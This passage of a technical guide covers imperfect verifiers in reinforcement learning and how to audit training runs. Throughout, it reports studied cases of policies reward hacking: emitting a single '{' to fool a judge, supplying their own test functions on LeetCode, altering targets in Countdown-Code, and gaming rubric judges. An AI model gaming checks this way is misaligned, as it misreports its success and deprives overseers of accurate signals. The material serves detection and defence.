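"Certainly" and "python" led to different outcomes because the policy associated them with different behavior. Responses with "Certainly" mostly went on to solve the problem properly, while responses with "python" did not. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

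$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

Here S_t is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and A*_i is the advantage that response i would get from a perfect verifier. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than other responses to the same prompt.

The researchers then ran 51 more training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. Four examples show the pattern:

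| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The last two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, but only the common one ruined the policy, making the model repeat its instructions instead of answering. The rarer one faded as the policy learned to solve the problems without it. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with correct responses.

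A tester can estimate both quantities before training. They can count how often the policy writes each wrong-answer pattern that the verifier accepts, then use the labelled audit set to check whether responses with that pattern are right more or less often than other responses to the same prompts. Common patterns whose responses are mostly wrong are the most urgent to fix. The experiment doesn't establish a safe frequency, since it covered only a narrow range on one task.

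The estimate also applies only to the policy that produced the responses. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model never wrote "python", so that flaw had no effect. Accepting approximate answers, which had caused only plateaus before, caused a collapse at every margin tested except the smallest.

A verifier with a lower starting FPR can produce a worse policy. The researchers compared a verifier that accepted answers within a margin on either side of the right one with versions that accepted wrong answers only above it or only below it. The one-sided verifiers accepted strictly fewer wrong answers and started with a lower FPR, but they produced worse policies, especially with OLMo. This is probably because a policy that aims for the middle of a symmetric range is aiming at the right answer, while a one-sided range rewards consistent over- or underestimation.

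### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues found a similar problem with a real model judge. They used a hybrid verifier, in which a model judge reviewed only the responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. On a fixed set of such responses, fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter judge raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with several versions of the reward. The table shows the best average score on mathematics benchmarks in each run:

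| Reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker alone | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| With the original judge | 57.3 | Not tested |
| With the fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 |

On DeepScaleR, the reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as "{", or with long stretches of meaningless text. The fixed test set did not measure how the judge would treat such answers, because ordinary models rarely write them.

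A more accurate judge can still be hard to exploit. xVerify-3B-Ia was more accurate than the fine-tuned judge on the same fixed data, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. It outputs a verdict directly, without written reasoning that a strange answer could influence.

Testing judges with deliberately bad answers predicted exploitation during training better than accuracy did, but imperfectly. The fine-tuned judge accepted answers made of empty symbols as correct 29.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for xVerify-3B-Ia. The original judge accepted them 23.6% of the time, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. If so, a stronger policy might find it.

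Plesner and colleagues saw a related failure with judges that predicted whether code would pass its tests. Both judges recognized more than 90% of passing results. The policy trained with the 30-billion-parameter judge ended with a true score of 0.869, while the one trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652. The smaller judge had lower precision, and its reward kept rising as the true score fell. By then each judge was assessing a different policy's output, so the comparison can't show which property of the judge caused the damage.

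### Why some studies find noise harmless

The studies seem to disagree mostly because they examined different kinds of errors. Plesner and colleagues found that training tolerated random flips that changed from one encounter to the next, which a policy cannot learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues also found that training tolerated random errors, and they saw plateaus or collapse only with false positives that the policy could reliably produce. The weak MBPP tests are an intermediate case. Their errors were systematic, but training barely increased them, and the measured harm was small.

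Errors can also come from wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier evidence for learning from entirely wrong labels relied on contaminated data, in which some of those labels were actually right. According to Gupta and Joshi, using a model's own wrong answers as the key lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Even with all labels wrong, the policy seems to have improved somewhat on its starting point, which the equation would not predict for a negative J. Some of the gain may have come from learning to format answers properly.

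A rising benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a verifier works. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, which have a J of zero, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. The gains did not carry over to Llama or OLMo models, and researchers still disagree about the cause. One possible cause is that the Qwen model's training data included the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%.

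Differences in the training setup also matter. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in the experiments of *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which used a fixed budget, a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and no cap on the size of updates. Restoring the cap recovered about 6 points in a short test.

### Correcting the gradient for known error rates

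If a tester knows the error rates, the training program can try to compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways to do this. The *backward correction* applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to each reward r:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

The expected value of this corrected reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. With the table's verifier, an accepted response gets 0.95/0.85, or 1.12, and a rejected one gets −0.05/0.85, or −0.06.

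In GRPO, the correction has no effect if the program applies it before calculating advantages, because it shifts and scales all the rewards in a group equally and the advantage formula undoes both changes. Both published methods therefore apply their corrections after this step. A small J is a problem, as it is when estimating accuracy, because the correction multiplies the variance by about 11 at J = 0.3.

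The *forward correction* needs only the FNR. One weighting with this property gives each accepted response a weight of FNR and each rejected one a weight of −(1 − FNR). With the table's verifier, those weights are 0.1 and −0.9, and the averages are

$$\text{correct: } 0.9(0.1) + 0.1(-0.9) = 0 \qquad \text{wrong: } 0.05(0.1) + 0.95(-0.9) = -0.85$$

On average, correct responses get no push and wrong ones get a push of −J. Making wrong responses less likely makes correct ones more likely, so the policy moves in the right direction even though the calculation doesn't use the FPR. Cai and colleagues estimate the FNR during training by sending about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small model.

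Corrections for verifier errors help most when the errors match the corrections' assumptions. Gupta and Joshi report that, with artificial false negatives tied to the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues' corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which estimates both error rates from a small labelled set, gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics with reward models. On APPS, a set of programming problems, it raised one small model's accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% and another's from 8.6% to 8.7%.

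Both methods assume that J is positive and that errors depend only on whether the response is correct. In practice, *Noise-corrected GRPO* also uses a single pair of error rates for all prompts. In the earlier example with an average J of 0.835, it would strengthen the updates on every prompt, including those where J is −0.2 and the updates point the wrong way. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on labels taken from the model's own wrong answers, even when it used the true error rates.

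Neither method has been tested on false positives that the policy can exploit, but there is good reason to expect both to fail. The correction treats all accepted responses in a group alike, so it cannot favor a correct response over a wrong one that the verifier accepted. The estimated error rates also go out of date as the exploit spreads. Fixing the verifier, as the renamed check did for logic puzzles, removes the reward for the exploit. Corrections based on audits of individual rollouts can also tell accepted responses apart.

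Egashira and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of using the exact verifier on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. With the exact verifier on one step in 10, most runs that had plateaued were only delayed. The "python" policy still collapsed at that rate, though more slowly, and needed the exact verifier on every second step to avoid collapse. In most of these runs, the policy kept writing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every response and so provided no training signal, which meant that nearly all the learning came from steps that used the exact verifier.

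## Auditing a run while it trains

A policy can learn to exploit a verifier within a few dozen steps, so an audit of the untrained policy can quickly go out of date. Repeating the audit requires more labels, whereas the training program already logs every prompt, rollout, verdict and update. However, without another source of information about correctness, a monitor that reads this log cannot be guaranteed to detect when the policy starts to earn reward for wrong answers.

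### Two worlds with the same log

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible worlds with the same policy, verifier, prompts and training program. Every response that the verifier accepts is correct in world A, but some of those responses are wrong in world B.

Suppose the two runs also use the same random numbers. They then pick the same first prompt and sample the same response. The verifier's verdict depends only on the prompt and the response, so it is the same in both runs, and the policy gets the same update. The same is true of every later step, so the logs never diverge. A monitor that reads them gives the same answer in both worlds and must be wrong in one. If the random numbers differ, the monitor is exactly as likely to raise the alarm in world B as to raise a false alarm in world A.

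This argument holds even if the log includes the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. Monitoring response length, or anything else calculated from the log, therefore provides no guarantee.

Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't show which ones. Suppose world C reverses the correctness of every accepted response in world B. Both worlds contain false positives and produce the same log, but any guess about whether a particular accepted response is correct will be right in one world and wrong in the other. Automatic corrections that use only the log also fail, because an update that makes false positives rarer in world B makes correct responses rarer in world C. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model has this limitation, since it restricts how far the policy moves but doesn't direct it towards correct answers.

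Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier stays fixed, that it accepts every correct response, and that the monitor has no information about correctness beyond the verdicts. Allowing false negatives doesn't help the monitor, because it adds possible worlds without ruling out A or B. Outside knowledge can help. If every rollout in a mathematics run consists of "{", anyone who reads a few of them can rule out world A. Gupta and Joshi report that an AI agent auditing training runs flagged all six in which the policy had exploited its judge, and the agent may have relied on this kind of knowledge.

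The tests from earlier sections each bring in some outside information:

| Test | What it adds to the log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten reference answers | Which answers are mathematically equal | False positives on the forms tested |
| Renamed objects in a puzzle | A proper rule doesn't depend on names | Answers that list examples by name |
| Rewording | A paraphrase is as correct as the original | That one of two verdicts is wrong |
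| A second verifier | Another verdict on the same response | That one of two verifiers is wrong |
| A larger test suite | Expected outputs for more inputs | Programs that fail the new tests, some of them wrongly |
| A labelled audit | The trusted check's verdicts | Which sampled responses are wrong |

Only the labelled audit gives error rates on the policy's own output.

*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) proves a similar result for a learner that always receives a possibly biased reward and can spend extra resources to verify the true outcome. If two worlds look alike but have opposite outcomes, a learner that never verifies cannot guarantee a good policy in both. In an arithmetic experiment with an exploitable reward model, accuracy fell from 82% to 32% when the policy trained on that reward alone. When 5% of responses were verified, accuracy reached 98%, the same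 as when all were verified. The method predicts the outcome of every response and uses the verified outcomes to remove the bias in those predictions.

### Correcting the policy with audit labels

When an audit catches a false positive, the training program can push the policy away from it. The push can also make correct responses rarer, because the same parameters produce both. Moya and colleagues designed *projected audit correction* to avoid this. Let g be the direction in which a change of parameters raises the acceptance rate fastest, and h the direction that raises the probability of false positives fastest. The correction moves the policy against h after removing the part of h that lies along g:

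$$\text{correction} = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

Here λ sets the strength of the correction, which to first order does not change the acceptance rate. Every accepted response is either correct or a false positive, so if the verifier has no false negatives, any fall in false positives caused by the correction must come with an equal rise in correct responses. The method works only if the correction is stronger than the reward's push towards false positives. If the program audits each accepted response with probability ρ, it weights each false positive it catches by 1/ρ to keep the estimate of h unbiased.

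In the main experiment, each prompt gives six digits and a table for replacing each of them with two others, so the answer has 12 digits. The verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint with the right last two digits and at least one mistake before them, so a policy that copies the hint gets full reward. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then trained it for 20 rounds of GRPO. The results are averages over five seeds on test prompts:

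| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

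All five trained policies finish with an acceptance rate of about 99%, so the reward curve alone would not distinguish the ruined policy from the good ones. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took 72 labels per run, compared with about 293 for auditing all of them.

The labels seem to matter more than the projection, since the unprojected correction finished slightly higher. The projection did speed up early learning. After five rounds with full auditing, 85.0% of responses were correct with it and 65.6% without it. The task was unusually favorable to auditing because the labels were perfect and there was one dominant exploit, which the model had already learned from its fine-tuning data.

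### What to measure at each checkpoint

One good audit early in a run doesn't show that the rest of the run will go well. Moya and colleagues also simulated a simple policy whose verifier initially accepted two thirds of its responses. When 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, the share of correct responses kept rising. When 50% were wrong, it fell throughout. At 30%, it rose and then fell, even though the acceptance rate kept rising.

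The time between audits should be much shorter than the time an exploit takes to spread. Gupta and Joshi describe runs that settled into empty outputs within about 170 steps, so auditing every 200 steps could miss the whole change. Saving rollouts and verdicts about every 25 steps adds little overhead, and the tester can go back and label the rollouts saved between audits if a later audit suggests a problem.

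It helps to use the same evaluation prompts at every checkpoint, with one new response to each. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, and the first checkpoint matches the 1,000-rollout table from the first section. The figures for step 100 are invented:

| Measure | Step 0 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 39% | 60% |
| Share correct | 40% | 45% |
| Reward gap | −1 point | +15 points |
| False share | 7.7% | 30% |
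| FNR | 10% | 6.7% |
| Disagreement with a second verifier | 6% | 19% |
| Errors among newly accepted responses | None yet | 59% |

In a real run, most of these would be estimates from labelled samples, with the weights and intervals described earlier.

The *reward gap* shows how much of the apparent improvement is real. In the example, the reward rose by 21 points and the share of correct responses by only 5. The change in the gap is more informative than its level, because some verifiers score too high or too low from the start. Arunkumar and colleagues measured this starting bias on constructed explanations, then plotted the training reward and the exact reward for the same rollouts throughout each run. Most testers can't label every rollout, so they will have only a few points on the exact-reward curve.

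False positives and false negatives can cancel out in the gap, so the *false share* and *FNR* are also needed. Estimating the false share requires labels only for accepted responses, so it is easier to track than the FNR. But the false share tends to fall as the policy improves, which can hide a rising FPR. A rising FNR may mean the policy has begun to solve problems whose answers the verifier can't parse.

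The *disagreement rate* requires no labels, so the tester can compute it over every rollout. A sudden rise is a good reason to label a sample early. A steady rate is weaker evidence that the reward is still sound, because the policy may have found a response that both verifiers wrongly accept.

Coverage and the share of blank or invalid responses are also worth tracking. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the policy's choices are, as a sign that a run is healthy.

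When a reward combines several requirements, each requirement's checker should be tested on failures of that requirement. Suppose a program must give the right output and avoid a forbidden library, and a separate checker handles the library rule. As the policy learns to avoid the library, almost every new failure has some other cause. If the tester scores the library checker on how well it predicts overall success, even a perfect checker will look useless, and a worse one that happens to react to faulty code will look better. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) calls this *on-policy audit collapse*. In its study of heart recordings, acting on such an audit made the checker for one requirement worse and increased violations of that requirement. The tester also needs to keep old examples of each requirement's failures after the policy stops producing them.

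### Errors among newly accepted responses

The false share averages over every response the verifier accepts, including those it already accepted before training. The share of errors among newly accepted responses measures more directly what training adds. In the example, the verifier accepts responses to 270 prompts whose previous responses it rejected, and 160 of these new responses are wrong. This 59% error rate is about twice the overall false share.

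In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked this measure for policies that answered medical and science questions. Each question came with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria such as facts that a good answer should mention. A judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice in each field, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

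Every 25 steps, the researchers gave the policy's answers to 300 test questions to a panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They then calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but rejected it at the previous checkpoint.

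| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Scores on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, suggest that the medical policy trained with the weak judge did get worse. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain since the start. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. In both weak-judge runs, the training reward was highest at or near the final checkpoint, so it did not show that the policy had stopped improving.

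The kinds of mistakes the judges made hardly changed during training. They gave credit for criteria that the answer only partly met, claims that it implied but never stated, and statements that were merely on topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. An early audit would therefore have found the errors that later became common, and fixing them then should have been worthwhile.

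The level of the exploitation rate is harder to interpret than its trend. The policy writes a new answer at every checkpoint, so a borderline criterion can become newly credited by chance. A tester can estimate this effect by sampling twice from one checkpoint and treating the second set of answers as if it came from a later one. The reported rates are conservative because all three panel judges must reject a criterion, but the judges may miss the same errors. Each combination of judge and field also had only one training run.

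Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They sample answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. They call the difference the *self-internalization gap*, and it should shrink as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, it correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score. However, the calculation uses only the policy and the rubric, so the two-worlds argument still applies. The gap worked in these runs, perhaps because the policy wrote better answers when it could see the rubric, but an audit should confirm what it suggests.

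A low exploitation rate also doesn't rule out a decline in qualities that the rubric leaves out. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Part of the measuring sample should therefore be judged for overall quality without the reward's criteria.

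### Where to spend a limited number of labels

If the labels will also correct the policy, it matters which rollouts get them. In a group of K rollouts, suppose the verifier accepts k and rejects the rest. The advantage of each accepted rollout is

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

With 16 rollouts, a lone accepted response gets an advantage of 3.75, while each of 12 accepted responses gets 0.56. (The first section gave 3.87 for a lone acceptance because its standard deviation divides by K, not K − 1 as here.) A false positive therefore changes the policy most when the verifier accepts few other rollouts in its group. Twelve labels could cover 12 false positives in one group, with advantages totaling 6.7, or 12 false positives that are each the only accepted response in their group, with advantages totaling 45.

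Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, turn this into a procedure:

1. Sort the groups in a batch by how many rollouts the verifier accepted, starting with the fewest.
2. Run the trusted check on every accepted rollout in each group, in that order, until the labels run out. The budget is a fixed fraction of the accepted rollouts in the batch.
3. Replace the reward of each false positive with a penalty, then calculate the advantages.

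The researchers prove that this order is the best among plans that audit whole groups and choose them only by their number of acceptances. The proof assumes that a label's value doesn't rise with that number. This assumption can fail if false positives are concentrated in groups where the verifier accepts almost everything.

The size of the penalty determines whether the update discourages the exploit. Suppose a group has four false positives with reward 1 and 12 rejected responses with reward 0. If the audit resets the false positives to 0, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If it resets them to −1, the advantages reverse and the update pushes the policy away from the exploit. For an acceptance reward a and a rejection reward b, the penalty that reverses the advantages is 2b − a.

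Li and colleagues tested the procedure in two settings where about a quarter of rollouts were already false positives. In the first, Qwen3-4B solved LeetCode programming problems but could also earn the reward by supplying its own test function. The problem's real tests served as the trusted check. With a budget of one third of accepted rollouts and the same penalty each time, 40 more training steps gave these results:

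| Accepted rollouts audited | False positives in the last 10 steps, as a share of all rollouts | Labels per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 0 |
| Single rollouts chosen at random | 45.6–55.8% | About 2,650 |
| Whole groups in random order | 36.3–51.7% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Groups with the fewest acceptances first | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |

The ranges cover three seeds, and the unaudited run had one. The targeted audits used about half as many labels as the random ones because their budget shrank as the false positives disappeared. Their effect also depended on the penalty for false positives. In a variant that audited the eight groups with the fewest acceptances at each step, false positives made up 46.4% of rollouts when they received the ordinary rejection reward and 0.04% when they received the larger penalty.

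The other setting was Countdown-Code, where a policy has to combine given numbers to reach a target and can cheat by changing the target in its own file. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B, trained with an audit budget of 28%. In the first seed, targeted audits cut false positives to 0.08% with 1,403 labels, while auditing random groups left them at 50.1%. Auditing every accepted rollout took 5,089 labels, and its accuracy on new problems was within roughly two points of targeted auditing in each of three seeds. Two methods that audited at random and reweighted the results also suppressed the false positives, but their accuracy was 6 to 12 points lower, which the researchers attribute to the extra randomness in the updates.

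In Countdown-Code, an adapted version of projected audit correction raised false positives from about a quarter of rollouts to 64.8%. Without the projection, the correction lowered them only to 15.2%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Li and colleagues had to change the method after the original ruined the policy in a single step. Still, the good results on the digit task may not carry over to other training setups.

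Auditing too few rollouts can fail completely. On LeetCode, auditing 10% of accepted rollouts left false positives above 40% in both seeds tested, while auditing 20% nearly eliminated them. A tester can check a plan in advance by labelling the accepted responses to about 1,000 prompts, simulating the audit, and adding up the advantages that the false positives would receive. If the total is negative, the updates should discourage the exploit on balance. The sign of the total correctly predicted the outcome of 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which the researchers had recorded a prediction beforehand. The size of the total didn't reliably show which of two plans would work better.

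Correctness labels can miss an exploit that hasn't yet produced wrong answers. On the easiest third of new LeetCode problems, every response from the starting policy was correct, but 15% already supplied their own test function. By the end of the runs with randomly chosen groups, 84% to 95% of rollouts did so, about twice the share that were false positives. If an exploit leaves a recognizable trace, it makes sense to count the trace in correct responses too.

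These experiments used fairly small models, short runs and a trusted check that was reliable and easy to run. They also began after the exploit had appeared, so they don't show whether targeted audits would prevent one from emerging.

### Why correction and measurement need separate samples

Labels chosen to correct the policy give a biased estimate of the verifier's errors. In the first five steps of the LeetCode runs, when the policies were still similar, 55% to 63% of labels from targeted groups revealed a false positive, compared with 44% to 46% of labels from groups taken in random order. Estimating the share of false positives from the targeted labels would have overstated it by about 13 points.

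The bias can also change during a run, so even the trend may mislead. In LeetCode runs that used the weaker penalty, the share of false positives found in groups with at least 12 acceptances rose from about half to over 80% as the exploit spread. The groups with the fewest acceptances then contained no more false positives than randomly chosen groups, so labels from them would have understated the spread.

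Sampling weights can't correct this, because accepted rollouts in groups the budget never reaches have no chance of being labeled. Random audits with known sampling probabilities, like those of Moya and colleagues, can serve both purposes for accepted responses. But even these audits provide no information about the FNR, because they check only for false positives and never label rejected responses.

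The safest plan is to set aside a separate random sample of accepted and rejected rollouts for measurement and never use its labels in the reward. Li and colleagues labelled every training rollout for measurement but let only the budgeted labels change the rewards. With a more expensive check, the tester has to divide the budget between measurement and correction. Their targeted audits used about 35 labels per step on LeetCode, and a random sample of 200 accepted and 200 rejected rollouts every 20 steps would add another 20 per step. If there isn't enough money for both, measurement should probably come first, because without it the tester can't tell whether the correction is working.

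A different trusted check should judge at least part of the measuring sample. Once the trusted check's labels affect the reward, the policy can learn to exploit its blind spots too, and an audit using the same check won't detect this. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write outputs that also fooled the separate judge used for evaluation.

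### What to report about a run

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol so that readers can compare studies. Besides the verifier's error rates at the start and end of training, it asks for:

- the verifier's version, settings and coverage, and the separate grader used for evaluation
- separate tests of false positives and false negatives, with deliberately bad answers for model judges
- the trusted check's reward beside the training reward
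- results from both the final checkpoint and the best one
- several seeds, more than one model family, and comparison runs with random rewards and rewards for format alone
- results for individual problems and categories
- the audited reference answers, the verdicts and the code.

Measuring only at the start and end of a run can hide a decline in between. The medical policy trained with the weak judge still scored higher on HealthBench at step 450 than before training, so comparing those two points would have made the run look successful. Reporting the best checkpoint helps only if it is selected using something other than the training reward, which would have favored a checkpoint near the end. Measuring error rates at regular intervals would be a useful addition to the protocol.

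Results for individual problems can reveal damage that averages hide. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of policies that trained on their own majority answers. Average accuracy stayed flat or rose, but the policies lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't before. If developers release their saved rollouts and verdicts, others can label a new sample with a better check and recalculate the error rates without repeating the training.

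## Setting a stopping rule

A stopping rule turns audit results into an action. It is best to write the rule down before training starts, because a rising reward curve and the money already spent make it tempting to move the limit later. "Stopping" can mean four different decisions, and each needs a measured quantity, a limit, a permitted chance of error and an action. The limits below are only examples:

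| Decision | Measured quantity | Limit | Permitted error | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not starting a run | FPR on the untrained policy's rollouts; certified false positives | FPR of 10%; no certified false positive that the policy could easily produce | 5% chance of approving an FPR above 10% | Repair or replace the verifier |
| Pausing a run | False share at each checkpoint | 15% | 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run | Freeze the policy and label more rollouts |
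| Choosing an earlier checkpoint | Share correct on held-out prompts | Lower than at an earlier checkpoint | 5% chance of discarding a later checkpoint that is no worse | Keep the earlier checkpoint |
| Ending an audit | Strength of the evidence from the labels so far | 19 to 1 in either direction | 5% in each direction | Stop labelling |

The false share is a poor measure for deciding whether to start training. The weaker policy in the first section had a false share of 33% even though the verifier's FPR was 5%, so a 15% limit would have kept that policy from training. If the false share is high at the start, the limit for pausing should be set relative to that level.

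Limiting how often a judge may wrongly give credit before training starts can prevent many problems. Before training their medical and science policies, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the majority vote of their panel. GPT-4o-mini, which the policies later exploited, wrongly credited 10.3% of all rubric criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science. GPT-OSS-120B, which proved much harder to exploit, wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%. A limit of 8% would have excluded the weak judge from both fields, although such a limit is easy to pick in hindsight. Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier with a lower starting FPR can still train a worse policy, so the first row of the table also rules out certified false positives.

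To choose between two checkpoints, the tester can run both on the same held-out prompts, apply the trusted check, and compare only the prompts where the results differ. If the earlier checkpoint alone solves 40 prompts and the later one alone solves 20, the difference of 20 is about 2.6 standard errors, which is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint is better. With many checkpoints, the best score is probably due in part to luck, so the tester should measure that checkpoint's accuracy again on new prompts.

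### Proof of harm or proof of safety

A rule can pause training when an audit shows that the false share is above the limit, or when an audit fails to show that it is below the limit. These rules lead to different actions whenever the audit is inconclusive, which is common with small samples. Suppose the limit is 10%, the tester labels 51 accepted rollouts, and each conclusion may be wrong 0.5% of the time:

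| Wrong responses among 51 | Conclusion | Pause only if harm is shown | Pause unless safety is shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 10% | Continue | Continue |
| 1 to 11 | Neither | Continue | Pause |
| 12 or more | Above 10% | Pause | Pause |

Both rules work badly at this sample size. If the true false share is 20%, twice the limit, the rule that pauses training only on proof of harm lets it continue about two-thirds of the time. If the true false share is 5%, half the limit, the rule that requires proof of safety pauses training 93% of the time. The audit would need about 500 labels for a policy with a 5% false share to pass 95% of the time.

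Requiring proof of safety makes sense when a pause causes little disruption, or when the verifier is new and nobody has tested it on a similar policy. A tester who can't collect 500 labels per checkpoint could start with fewer, label more rollouts if the result is inconclusive, and pause only if the larger sample is also inconclusive. Either way, the rule needs labels. Moya and colleagues proved that a tester can't tell from the training log alone which accepted responses are wrong.

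### Labelling until the evidence is strong enough

Fixing the sample size in advance wastes labels when the answer is obvious early. The *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the tester check after every label. It compares two possible values of the false share, one acceptable and one not. For 5% and 15%, after w wrong and c correct responses, the evidence for 15% over 5% is

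$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.15}{0.05}\right)^{w} \times \left(\frac{0.85}{0.95}\right)^{c} \approx 3^{w} \times 0.895^{c}$$

With both error probabilities set at 5%, the test raises the alarm when Λ reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and clears the verifier when Λ falls to 1/19. Each wrong response triples Λ, so three in a row at the start of an audit bring it to 27 and raise the alarm. With a 5% false share, an audit would begin this way only once in 8,000 times. Each correct response is much weaker evidence, so it takes 27 correct responses in a row to clear the verifier.

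A simple score gives almost the same decisions. The tester adds 10 points for each wrong response and subtracts 1 for each correct one. The tester raises the alarm if the score reaches +27 and clears the verifier if it reaches −27. A single wrong response therefore delays clearance from the 27th label to the 38th.

On average, the test needs about 55 labels if the false share is 5% and about 45 if it is 15%. A fixed sample with the same error probabilities would need about 95 labels.

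The error probabilities hold only at the two chosen values. The verifier in the first section has a false share of 7.7%, and the test would raise the alarm on it about a quarter of the time. If 7.7% is acceptable, the lower value should be at least that, which brings the two values closer together and requires more labels. The test also assumes independent labels, so the tester should draw accepted rollouts at random, with no more than one per prompt.

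### When the false share drifts

Wald's test assumes that the false share is constant, but training can change it. Suppose the tester labels 200 accepted rollouts while the false share is 5%, keeping a running score without ever clearing the verifier. The score will be around −90. If the false share then jumps to 15%, the score will take roughly 180 more labels to reach +27, because the new errors must first offset the earlier good results.

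A *cumulative-sum test* fixes this by never letting the score fall below zero:

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + x_n)$$

Here x is +10 for a wrong response and −1 for a correct one. Earlier good results no longer offset a later change. If the score is at zero when the jump happens, an alarm at 27 now comes about 34 labels later on average. The score also carries over between checkpoints, so evidence from small audits can accumulate. If the tester labels 20 rollouts at each checkpoint and finds 3 wrong each time, the score rises by about 13 per checkpoint and reaches 27 during the third.

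This test can't show that the verifier is sound, and it will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. With a constant false share of 5% and an alarm level of 27, false alarms come about every 460 labels on average, so a run with ten audits of 50 labels each is more likely than not to have one. Raising the alarm level to 47 makes false alarms about ten times rarer and adds only about 30 labels to the delay, which seems well worth it.

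### One error budget for the whole run

Running a separate test at each checkpoint raises the chance of making at least one error. With ten independent tests that each have a 5% chance of error, that chance is about 40%. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% among the tests, so that each of the ten has a 0.5% chance of error.

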